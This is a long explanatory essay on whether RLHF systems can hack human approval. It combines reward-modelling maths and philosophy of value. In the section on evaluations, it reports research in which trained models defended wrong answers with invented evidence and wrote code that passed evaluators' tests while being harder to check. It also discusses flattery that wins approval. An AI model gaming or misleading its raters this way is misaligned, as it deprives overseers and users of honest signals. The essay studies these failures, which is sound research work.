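# Can human approval be hacked when approval itself defines success?

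## How does human approval become a training target, and what counts as hacking it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Developers use it when they cannot write down in advance what a good output is. People choose which outputs they prefer, and training then makes the system more likely to produce outputs of that kind. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and is now one of several stages in training language models.

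A long-standing worry about this kind of training is reward hacking, also called gaming, which means raising the measured reward in a way that fails to serve, or even harms, the goal it was meant to represent. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups and never followed the track. Anyone watching could tell that the boat was failing, because a race has a finish line. It is much less clear what it would mean to hack a reader's approval of a poem they requested, because there is no comparable test of success.

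### From comparisons to a reward

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the basic process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons of its outputs and train a second model, the reward model, on those comparisons. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher on the reward model.

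Lambert illustrates a comparison with two poems. In February 2025 he asked two chatbots, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One, in rhymed couplets, has the fish dreaming of the ocean, and the other plays on the goldfish's supposed three-second memory. A rater (anyone whose ratings feed the training, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user) reads both and marks one as better. This mark is the rating. The training process receives only the rating, not the rater's approval, which is their favourable judgment of the poem.

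To turn marks into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each item a score r and assumes that the chance of a judge preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the first goldfish poem has a score of 2 and the second a score of 1. The predicted chance that a rater picks the first poem is e² / (e² + e¹), which is about 7.39 / 10.11, or 73 percent. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73 percent. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent.

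The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. For each recorded comparison, training computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the first poem and 1.31 if the rater chose the second. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average penalty over the whole dataset. Afterwards, the reward model can score poems that no rater has seen.

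The scores have no zero point, so a high score does not mean that a poem is good. As Lambert notes, the chosen answer in a comparison is only better than the alternative, and both may be poor. The formula also fits the data equally well whether raters are detecting a quality in the poem or the score merely summarizes what they happen to like.

The last step is to optimize for the reward model's score. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one that scores highest. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Both methods make the outputs drift from those of the original model. Researchers measure this drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers commonly penalize or cap the drift because a reward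 model is least reliable on outputs unlike those it was trained on.

### A definition, and a puzzle

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the phenomenon. It concerns two reward functions and a set of policies. A policy is a rule for acting; for a language model, it is a way of answering prompts. Write J₁(π) for the expected reward of policy π under one function and J₂(π) for its expected reward under the other. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

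J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If J₁ is the proxy used in training and J₂ is the true reward, switching from policy π to π′ raises the proxy score but lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is not hackable, because switching to a higher-scoring set of rooms never leaves the owner with fewer clean rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores higher by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner gets one clean room instead of two.

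If the two reward functions are identical, hacking is impossible, because it would require a policy π′ that scores both higher and lower than π on the same scale. The same holds for functions that give policies different scores but rank them all in the same order.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set includes all randomized policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order, or if one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same value. One short version of the proof starts with a policy that is best under both functions and one that is worst under both, and mixes them with a weighted coin toss. Any other policy π matches some mixture in proxy value and some mixture in true value. If the two mixtures have different weights, a mixture halfway between them beats π on one function and loses to it on the other, which the definition forbids.

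Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict, since it counts a pair as hackable even when no realistic training run would encounter the policies that make it so. But a hackable pair has not necessarily been hacked, and the strictness does no harm when the question is what hacking is.

For most uses of RLHF, the theorem is a warning about imperfect proxies, but it becomes a puzzle when approval is itself the standard. Suppose a good poem is simply one that its reader approves of, and training maximizes that approval. Then the proxy and the true reward are the same function, and nothing the system does to win approval, including flattering the reader, can count as hacking. Anyone who says the system gamed its readers has to name a function other than the approval it won, on which it did worse.

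### When there are facts to check

The second function is easy to name when a question has a right answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguished three rewards: whether an output is correct, whether a human evaluator with limited time rates it correct, and the automatic proxy that training maximizes. They then measured how RLHF affected the first two.

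In one task, the model read a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Several readers without a time limit had already determined the right answer. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and an average of 34 tests per problem determined whether they were correct. Training used only the two simplest tests to reward programs, because a pilot study had found that human evaluators tended to rely on a few simple tests of their own. After training, 35 freelancers judged the answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. None of them knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

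| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted as correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for general chat | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

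Correctness barely changed, and in the first of these setups it fell by 1.8 points while approval rose. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) claims more broadly that reward hacking encourages indifference to truth, which shows up as empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims as well as flattery.

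The main finding is now in serious doubt. Other researchers inspected the code and found that the reward model had scored arguments about a passage without access to the passage. The model in training had seen only a short opening fragment, which for about 86 to 88 percent of the questions did not contain enough to determine the answer, so on those questions it could learn only to sound right. When the researchers supplied the full passages, used a newer base model and asked for reasoning before the answer, the result reversed, and the share of correct answers rose along with the reward, reaching about 70 percent.

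That re-run covered only one of the three setups, the one with the general reward model, and did not repeat the human evaluations. The missing text was also not the whole explanation, because when the critics cut the passages short again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the hacking did not return. The original team replied that truncated inputs are common in practice and that withholding the passage imitated hurried human judges. The critics accept that optimizing for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but the study no longer supports a confident estimate of how much ordinary RLHF does so. It still shows clearly what hacking would consist of here, since both sides agreed to test for it by counting correct answers.

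### Three requests without an answer key

Much of what people ask language models to do has no objective measure of success. Writing tasks alone make up more than 40 percent of interactions, according to *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study of writing preferences. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) notes that creative writing, unlike mathematics or programming, has no ground-truth answers, which makes it hard to design rewards for.

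A rater can check that the goldfish poem is short and about a goldfish. Beyond that, judging which poem is better is a matter of taste.

Advice is a mixed case. A user might ask an assistant whether to take a job in another city with higher pay and longer hours. The rent in the new city and the state of the employer's finances are facts. Whether the move is worth making depends on what the user cares about, and the user may see that differently after a year in the job.

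The third request involves a trade-off between values. A user wonders whether to let an assistant read all of their email and messages so it can handle bookings and reminders without being asked. Two people could agree on every fact about how the company stores the data and still disagree about how much privacy the convenience is worth.

### Four places where a gap can open

Suppose that no standard exists beyond people's judgment for any of the three requests. Philosophers dispute this, but even if it is true, it does not rule out hacking, because "human judgment" can refer to several different functions. Wherever two of them differ, a system can do better on one and worse on the other. This could happen in four places.

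- Between the reward model and the rater. The reward model gives a high score to a poem that the rater, on reading it, would dislike.
- Between the rating and the judgment. A user gives the job advice a thumbs-up because it was friendly, while privately thinking it was poor advice.
- Between judgment now and considered judgment. A user is happy tonight to hand over all their messages, but would not be after learning who can read them and thinking it over for a week.
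- Between judgment before and after the system's influence. After months with the assistant, the user has come to care less about privacy, and approves of an arrangement that they would once have refused.

Ratings, reflection and influence are all open to argument. Someone who takes approval as the standard can ask, for instance, why the judgment a user would reach after a week should outrank the one the user actually made. But they can't defend a reward model that mispredicts its rater, because it is wrong about the approval itself.

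### Errors in the reward model

A reward model is trained to predict how raters would score an output. A wrong prediction is a mistake about a poem's quality if raters' approval is what makes the poem good, and a mistake about the evidence for its quality if approval is only fallible evidence. On either view, the proxy (the model's prediction) and the true reward are different functions, and a system that exploits the difference between them is hacking.

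The standard experiments on this problem happen to test its purest form, in which approval alone defines success. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how far developers can optimize against a reward model before the results get worse. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The set-up defined success as a high score from the gold model, so there was no further fact about whether an answer was good. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's choices, optimized against the proxies, and tracked both scores.

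The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. At small d the first term dominates and more optimization helps. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and beyond that point every further step makes the answers worse by the gold model's own lights. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula with data for n up to 1,000 and then used it to predict results for n up to 60,000, with success.

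Random error alone would not produce such a decline. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would still raise the gold score, though more slowly because some of the selection would be for noise. The decline may instead occur because the proxy's errors are largest on the unusual outputs that heavy optimization reaches.

More data helps, though slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the best attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of log(M) or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. The dependence on M closely fitted the results of experiments with a much larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. K should therefore grow with log(M), because a tighter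 cap gives up available improvement and a looser one risks over-optimization. These experiments also used a model as the judge, and the paper leaves a test with human preferences to future work.

Reward models in actual use have exploitable errors. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that a reward model at the top of a public ranking could score meaningless text well above GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Reward models seem especially weak at judging taste. *Beyond Correctness* tested them on 1,800 pairs of texts, with differences in grammar, factual accuracy and length removed so that only the subjective quality of the writing differed. Reward models of the usual kind, which reach 95 percent accuracy on a benchmark of more objective tasks, agreed with the human preference 52.7 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Models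 that reason in words before giving a verdict did considerably better, but their accuracy was also unstable across genres. So the usual reward model would do little better than guessing at a reader's judgment of the goldfish poem, and that judgment may be the only measure of the poem's success.

Hacking of this kind is easy to expose because the rater can look at the output. A reader who gets gibberish instead of a poem can reject it without any expertise in poetry. Wen and colleagues, explaining why they studied people and not just proxies, note that humans can reject a bad output once they recognize it, which stops the harm.

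## Does approval make an answer good, or only show that it is good?

Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro* contains an early version of this question. Socrates asks Euthyphro what holiness is, and Euthyphro answers that the holy is whatever the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love it because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it.

In the translation on Perseus, an online library of classical texts, Socrates argues that a thing is a carried thing because someone carries it, not the other way around. In the same way, a thing is loved by the gods because the gods love it. Euthyphro agrees, and he also agrees that the gods love holy things because those things are holy. But if being holy and being loved by the gods were the same property, he could swap one for the other and would have to say that the gods love holy things because the gods love them. So the properties must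 differ, and Euthyphro has mentioned something that happens to holy things without explaining what makes them holy.

The argument depends on Euthyphro agreeing that the gods love the holy because it is holy. Socrates gives no reason for this, and someone who thinks the gods' love makes things holy would deny it.

If people take the place of the gods, the two answers become two views about approval. On the constitutive view, approval, whether actual or idealized, makes an output good. On the evidential view, approval is fallible evidence of a quality that does not depend on it. A poem's quality would then be a little like a parcel's weight, which people can estimate well or badly by lifting the parcel.

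Agreement among raters cannot settle whether approval makes an answer good or only shows that it is good. Euthyphro first defines the holy as what the gods love, but the gods quarrel, so the same act could be both holy and unholy. He then narrows the definition to what all the gods love, and Socrates asks his question about this version. Likewise, if every rater preferred the rhymed goldfish poem, they might prefer it because they noticed it was better, or it might be better because they prefer it.

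### The two views and the three requests

On the constitutive view, the goldfish poem is good for a reader because that reader likes it, and another reader who dislikes it has made no mistake. On the evidential view, a reader can be wrong about the poem, for example by skimming it and misjudging whether the joke about the fish's memory is well timed.

With the job advice, the user can approve of both the advice and the life it leads to. Someone might hold that the move is good for the user only if the user would want that life, which is a constitutive view of well-being. The same person could still treat a thumbs-up for the advice as only evidence that it is good, since the user gave it before living in the new city. Few people would hold that approving of advice is enough to make it good, because advice serves a further purpose.

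The constitutive view implies that the right balance between convenience and the privacy of the messages is whatever the user accepts. On the evidential view, a user who knows all the facts can still give privacy too little weight. The inbox also contains messages from other people, and it is hard to see how the user's approval could make exposing those acceptable.

The answer may vary by request. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the proper role of raters depends on the kind of standard behind the question they are answering. Whether a medication dose is correct does not depend on anyone's opinion, but whether a lyric is offensive depends only on what some community believes or values. A single rater who finds the lyric harmless can still be wrong, because the rater is only one source of evidence about the community. Any particular approval can therefore be mistaken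 even when the standard consists entirely of people's attitudes.

### The case for approval as the standard

A simple argument for the constitutive view is that feelings, unlike beliefs, do not describe anything and so cannot be mistaken. Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) sets out this argument before qualifying it. If a thousand people hold different opinions on a matter of fact, only one can be right, but their different feelings about a poem can all be right because none of those feelings represents anything in the poem. Beauty would then exist only in the mind of the person contemplating it, and arguing about it would be as pointless as arguing about whether a dish is really sweet or bitter.

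Hume thought that common sense also holds some judgments of taste to be better than others. Someone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet, as Milton's equal would seem to him as wrong as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife. Other people ignore such a reader's verdict rather than treat it as a sign of different but equally sound taste.

Hume's solution is that beauty exists in the mind, but not every mind is equally fit to judge it. Certain qualities in objects naturally please people, but a defect in the person can block the effect, just as a man with a fever cannot judge flavours. An object's true colour is the one it appears to have in daylight to a healthy eye, even if colour is only an appearance. Similarly, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of what Hume called true judges, critics with good sense, a delicate taste, practice, experience of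 comparing works, and freedom from prejudice.

Hume illustrated delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of wine. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other of iron, and everyone laughs at them. When the cask is empty, an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. The key proves that the two men had tasted something real, but whether a hint of leather makes wine worse still depends on how the wine pleases a fine palate.

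According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, Hume's position can be read in conflicting ways because his terms are old-fashioned. The judges' verdict might be what makes a poem beautiful, or it might be the best available evidence that the poem has the qualities that naturally please. On both readings, an ordinary reader's approval is only evidence that the poem is beautiful. But Hume did not let critics overrule pleasure by citing rules. He wrote that if the supposed faults in the Italian poet Ariosto really did please readers, they could not be faults.

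John Stuart Mill applied a similar test to well-being. Its root idea, according to Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), is that if a person is fully acquainted with two options and prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that option does more for their well-being, whatever else may be true of the two. For the user with the job offer, the test would be which life they would prefer if they knew both from experience. Nobody can live both, which is one of several difficulties in specifying what a fully informed person would want.

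Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, gave the idea a general form, in which something is a value exactly when people would tend to value it under ideal conditions. By ideal conditions he mainly meant being able to imagine accurately what the thing would be like. The theory is subjective in that it defines value by people's attitudes, but people can still be wrong about what is valuable when they are badly placed to judge. Lewis conceded that although his theory does not quite imply that different things would have been valuable if people had been disposed differently, it "comes too close for comfort".

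The attraction of such theories goes beyond matters of taste. Lewis's paper first appeared in a symposium, Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), *Dispositional Theories of Value*, in which Michael Smith described a puzzle that dispositional theories could solve. Moral judgments seem to express beliefs, yet a person who makes one normally has some motive to act on it. Motives require desires, and a belief does not seem able to guarantee a desire. A dispositional theory removes the conflict by treating the belief as one about what the person would desire under suitable conditions. For example, a user who believes they would want the quieter job if they saw clearly what each job involved already has a belief about their own desires. If value were wholly independent of desire, something else would have to explain why recognizing it moves anyone.

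### Why correct approval at all?

People often seem to be wrong about what is good for them. Sobel gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. A person can also miss a benefit by not wanting it, like someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it. Cases like these count against the view that actual approval is enough, so nearly all defenders of a constitutive view appeal instead to approval under improved conditions, a move called idealization.

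Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asked what entitles people who think approval makes something good to count only the approval people would give under ideal conditions. He used the example of a watch. Charging its battery can make it more reliable, and this makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch determined the correct time, a flat battery could not make it wrong, and accuracy would be no reason to charge it.

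His argument can be set out in four steps.

1. Philosophers who hold that our responses make things good usually count only the responses we would have under better conditions.
2. The natural reason for improving a way of judging is that it will then track an independent truth more reliably.
3. On these philosophers' own view, there is no independent truth about value for the responses to track.
4. So they need some other reason for the improvement, and without one it is ad hoc.

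Enoch considered other reasons to prefer idealized responses to actual ones. One is that they give more plausible verdicts. He replied that many theories could match the verdicts people want, and that a good theory needs something more in its favour. Another is that people already treat informed desires as more authoritative, since they try to imagine an option fully before trusting their desire for it. Enoch thought the best explanation of this habit is an implicit belief in independent facts about value, which fuller imagination helps people discover. That belief would explain the habit even if it were false.

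Defenders of the constitutive view therefore have to choose which responses count. Counting every actual response fits the idea that responses make things good, but it gives implausible results. Counting only idealized responses gives more plausible results, but the idea that responses make things good no longer seems to support doing so.

Developers who design rewards face the same problem when they try to improve ratings. They might give raters more time, show them the relevant facts and discard ratings they gave while tired. If quality is independent of approval, these changes make the ratings a more accurate measure of it. But if approval makes an answer good, then the answers that tired raters approved were good too, and the developers seem to be replacing one standard with another.

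### The ice-cream test

Sobel's reply begins with a careful test of which ice cream flavour a person likes best. The testers have the person cleanse their palate between samples so that one flavour does not affect the next. They vary the order, in case a lingering taste of toothpaste spoils the first sample, and make sure the person is equally hungry each time. They can also run the test double-blind. These precautions improve the person's responses without assuming that any flavour is the correct favourite.

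The test aims to get some facts right, namely what it is like to eat each flavour. Which flavour is good is not one of these facts, because the taster's preference determines that once they have an accurate impression of every flavour. Sobel argues that the constitutive view itself requires this accuracy. If wanting something is what makes it good for a person, the person has to want that very thing. The woman in his example wants the marriage she imagines, which is different from the one she would actually get.

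Sobel also rejected Enoch's claim that anyone who grounds value in desire should start from people's actual desires. Enoch had argued that such theories appeal because they connect a person's good to the person as they are, and that idealization weakens this connection. Sobel answered that people do not feel alienated from something good just because they did not know they would like it. For example, visitors to a town ask locals which restaurants to try, and it would be strange for them to refuse the advice for fear of forming desires alien to them.

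The reply justifies only some corrections to a rating. It gives a reason to let the reader of the goldfish poem read it twice in a quiet room, and to inform the other user about who can read their messages. But it doesn't justify overruling a reader who has taken in everything about both poems and still prefers the one critics find trite. Hume's list of qualifications goes further, because it includes practice. Practice helps a reader notice more in a poem, but it may also change what the reader enjoys, and accuracy alone does not favour the later taste over the earlier one.

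The example also has a weakness, because the taster may have wanted all along to eat whichever flavour they would enjoy most. In that case the test only helps them satisfy a desire they already have, and it does not show that information should be allowed to change what a person wants for its own sake. Sobel replied that Enoch could not use this objection, because Enoch also demands a justification from philosophers who count only a person's existing basic desires. That is a fair reply to Enoch, but it does not answer the objection itself. The ice-cream test is a poor guide to the case of a user who cares about privacy for its own sake, because that user is not choosing a means to enjoyment.

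In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch rejected Sobel's defence. He repeated that philosophers who base value on people's responses rarely count all actual responses and instead privilege some. In 2005 he had already asked those who privilege a person's basic desires, or the desires a person most identifies with, why only some desires should count. Sobel's answer for informed desires is that they respond to what their objects are really like. A critic can still ask why that gives them more authority, if desires had authority simply because they were the person's own. The disagreement lasted at least until 2018, when Enoch's *David Sobel, From Valuing To Value* reviewed the book in which Sobel defended subjectivism at length.

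Enoch conceded from the start that his argument does not count against one revisionary view, though he did not endorse it. This view accepts that ordinary talk about value assumes independent facts, holds that the assumption is mistaken, and proposes a revised concept that keeps the useful parts of the practice, including the habit of becoming informed before choosing. Sobel points out that many prominent defenders of idealization, including Lewis, had offered their theories in this spirit, so the concession greatly weakens Enoch's conclusion.

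Developers can take the revisionary route more easily than philosophers can. A developer training a reward model has to choose a target, and can openly choose informed approval. The developer needs practical reasons for that choice, such as the harm people suffer when they act on false beliefs, but does not need to prove that "good" has always meant informed approval.

### What counts as hacking on each view

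Skalse and colleagues' definition of hacking requires two functions, a proxy that rises and a true reward that falls. The views differ on what the true reward is when the proxy is raters' approval of a system.

| What makes an answer good | True reward | Can a system hack approval? |
|---|---|---|
| A quality independent of approval | That quality | Yes |
| Actual approval | The approval that the answer wins | No |
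| Informed approval | The approval that the rater would give with an accurate picture | Yes |

Suppose that an assistant can answer the question about messages in two ways. A short, cheerful answer gets approval from 80 percent of users, but only 40 percent would approve of it if they knew who could read their messages. A fuller answer that explains who can read them gets approval from 65 percent, and 60 percent would approve of it with an accurate picture. Training on approval favours the short answer. Switching to it raises actual approval but lowers informed approval, so on the third view the switch is a hack. If only actual approval counts, the short answer is better.

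Even if approval makes an answer good, a system can exploit a reward model that mispredicts approval, or a rating that fails to express it. It cannot, however, win real approval with a bad answer. This view is consistent, and developers who hold it don't have to decide which of a user's judgments deserve respect. But it implies that successful flattery serves the user well. Someone who holds it can still object that the short answer is dishonest, but not that it served the user worse.

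A developer who accepts the evidential view and one who defines success as informed approval would both distrust the 80 percent. They would disagree if users learned everything relevant and still approved. The second developer would have no remaining objection. On the evidential view, all those users could still be mistaken, but showing this would require some further kind of evidence, and for a poem it is hard to say what that evidence would be.

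Developers also have to decide whose approval matters. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model built with RLHF, its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Coyne recounts that they tended to screen out applicants for the rating work who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. The raters' approval therefore served as evidence of the researchers' approval. An answer that the raters loved but the researchers would have rejected was a failure, even though the only standard was human judgment. Coyne calls this the extension model, because the raters extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider.

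Coyne contrasts it with an authority model, in which a representative group of raters has the standing to decide how a system should behave. He recommends this model for politically controversial questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on a disputed election or decline to answer. Approval then settles what the system should do, much as a vote can bind people who disagree with the result, but it neither makes an answer good nor serves as evidence that it is. Swaying these raters with flattery would be objectionable for the same reason as bribing a jury, which is wrong even if the verdict is correct.

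### Replacing preferences as the target

Some critics conclude that preferences are the wrong thing to aim at. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call the dominant approach "preferentist". On this view, human behaviour roughly maximizes the satisfaction of preferences, and being rational means maximizing expected utility. An AI system serving one person should therefore satisfy that person's preferences, and a system serving many people should satisfy their preferences in aggregate.

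The first part of this approach often takes the form of a model called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice c is given by

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)]),

where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfect optimization. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula used to train reward models, with the score in place of expected utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people also err in systematic ways, for instance when the framing of a question sways them. Choices alone do not reveal which part of a person's behaviour is error. The same record could come from someone who pursues their goals imperfectly or, absurdly, from someone who tries to frustrate them, and a general preference for simpler explanations does not rule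 out the second possibility.

Their deeper objection is that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. The user prefers the job in the other city because, say, the good pay or a sister living there outweighs the longer hours. Those reasons can be good or bad, but someone who treats the preference as basic has no grounds for criticizing it. Expected utility theory doesn't provide such grounds, because it doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. It may also be impossible to place some values on a common scale. The user with the inbox may have no settled preference between privacy and convenience until the assistant asks for one, in which case there was no prior approval for the rating to record.

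*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that a preference ordering mixes a person's values with other influences and does not record why the person prefers one thing to another. Economists have tried to repair preferences by correcting them for bias or by excluding choices made under conditions such as addiction. Each repair depends on a concept, such as bias or addiction, that the ordering does not supply. Enoch similarly complained that the corrections used in idealization seem to require a standard that the theory was supposed to do without.

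Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should meet normative standards suited to their social roles, rather than satisfy preferences, and that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate and agree on its standards. A general-purpose assistant would aim for the ideal of a good assistant. Raters could still contribute, but judging whether an answer meets a particular standard is different from stating an overall preference, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to current methods for conflating the two. If the agreed standard required an assistant to explain who can read a user's messages before asking for access, the short, cheerful answer would fail it, however many users approved. Hacking would then be easy to define as gaining approval by sacrificing the role's standards.

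The authors offer a research agenda and do not claim a decisive argument for any one thesis. Others have since taken up the criticism. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that current training methods treat preferences as uniform and fixed. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) goes further and argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often drive societies toward dysfunction. That argument presupposes some way of judging societies apart from what their members prefer. Yet the paper defends its own minimum standard for AI, which includes being accurate rather than flattering, as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want, so it still relies on a reflective form of approval.

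The proposal to negotiate standards raises Socrates' question again. If the stakeholders' agreement makes a standard right, people who misunderstand what an assistant does with private messages could make a careless standard right by agreeing to it. Requiring them to be informed first would face Enoch's challenge, though one could also give Sobel's answer. If their agreement is only evidence that a standard is right, the standard might still be wrong because they all missed something.

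Standards for roles also leave some questions to taste. They can cover much of what an assistant should do with a user's messages, and they can require advice about a job to be honest about the rent. They can require the goldfish poem to be short, to be about a goldfish, and perhaps to be written with its reader in mind. But they do not determine whether the couplets or the joke about memory is better, and the reader's own response may be the only basis for judging that.

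## Does a recorded rating express what the rater thinks?

A rating measures approval, and like any measurement it can be wrong. A rater comparing two of the goldfish poems side by side, perhaps late in a shift, clicks on one after a few seconds. Even if the rater's approval is all that makes a poem good, that click may not match what the rater thinks. Similarly, people are the authority on whether they are in pain, but they sometimes tick the wrong box on a form.

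The rating a person gives an output can depend on the conditions, such as the time available, the wording of the instructions and, when two poems are compared, which one is on the left. Training usually uses ratings collected under only one set of conditions. Suppose a system adds something that raises the rating under those conditions but gives up something the rater cares about more. The rating then rises while the rater's approval falls, which is hacking even if the rater's own judgment is the only standard.

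### Answers without opinions

People readily answer questions they have no opinion about. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave essentially random answers when interviewers asked them the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers have spent years refining how they combine ratings without first asking whether the ratings express preferences.

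Ratings can be arranged along a spectrum. Non-attitudes are at one end, where the rater clicks only because the task requires it. Constructed preferences are in the middle, and people form them on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, people choose differently when told of a 90 percent survival rate than when told of a 10 percent death rate. Genuine preferences are at the other end. They are stable over time and across wordings, and they predict what the person does. A measurement artefact is a failure of the rating process, as when a rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read the answer.

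A genuine preference can be weak. If a reader picks the rhymed poem in 75 percent of settings, its score under the Bradley-Terry model is ln 3, or about 1.1 points, higher than the alternative's. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be defensible. Training on the same ratings would be a mistake if the reader had no preference and the rhymed poem had only appeared more often on the side of the screen the reader tends to pick.

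To find out where a rating falls, they propose four checks on a rater's consistency:

- the same item at a later date
- the same content in different words
- the same pair in reverse order
- different items that bear on the same value

None of these checks would detect a difference in interpretation. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each can rate consistently while judging a different quality.

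### What two datasets show

Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these checks to two existing datasets. People score chatbots' answers in PRISM and rate the harmfulness of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100 in PluriHarms.

In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which one person gave identical answers to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One rater scored a chatbot's "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

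The researchers selected these cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the counts do not show how common non-attitudes are. The labels also depend on the researchers' view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. The rater may instead have used the scale in different ways when scoring the greeting. A faultless greeting might get 100 because nothing is wrong with it, or 50 because nothing about it is special.

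PluriHarms contained three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

In the paper, filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. The paper measures inconsistency by comparing the variance of a rater's scores on one theme, such as privacy, with the variance of random sets of the same rater's scores. A careful rater who scores mild privacy questions differently from serious ones could therefore count as inconsistent.

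The filter was also blunt. The researchers simulated panels of five raters drawn from the whole pool and compared them with panels from the more consistent half. The verdict changed for 17 prompts, and for 11 when they used the less consistent half instead. They give no comparison with dropping half the raters at random. The more consistent half did rate prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so the choice of raters matters. Whether filtering improves a reward model is an open question, as the researchers acknowledge.

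Very little of this evidence concerns taste. PluriHarms is entirely about harm, and 26 of the 44 PRISM cases were pleasantries or factual questions. The case most like the goldfish poem is a request for a short story about chicken and dumplings, which the chatbot answered with advice on planning a cookbook. The same rater scored that answer twice, giving it 100 and 50. The researchers classified none of the cases involving opinion or requested writing as non-attitudes.

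In matters of taste, a reader can prefer the couplets on Monday and the joke about memory on Friday without being wrong on either day. Monday's rating may accurately record Monday's approval and still be poor evidence of what the reader will enjoy next week, which is what developers want to predict.

### Changes over time, and shared pressures

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), measured how often people change their answers on cases not selected for inconsistency. Their participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six scenarios came up twice in every session, with the order of the details and the patients' positions shuffled. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated scenario changed about 6 to 20 percent of the time on average.

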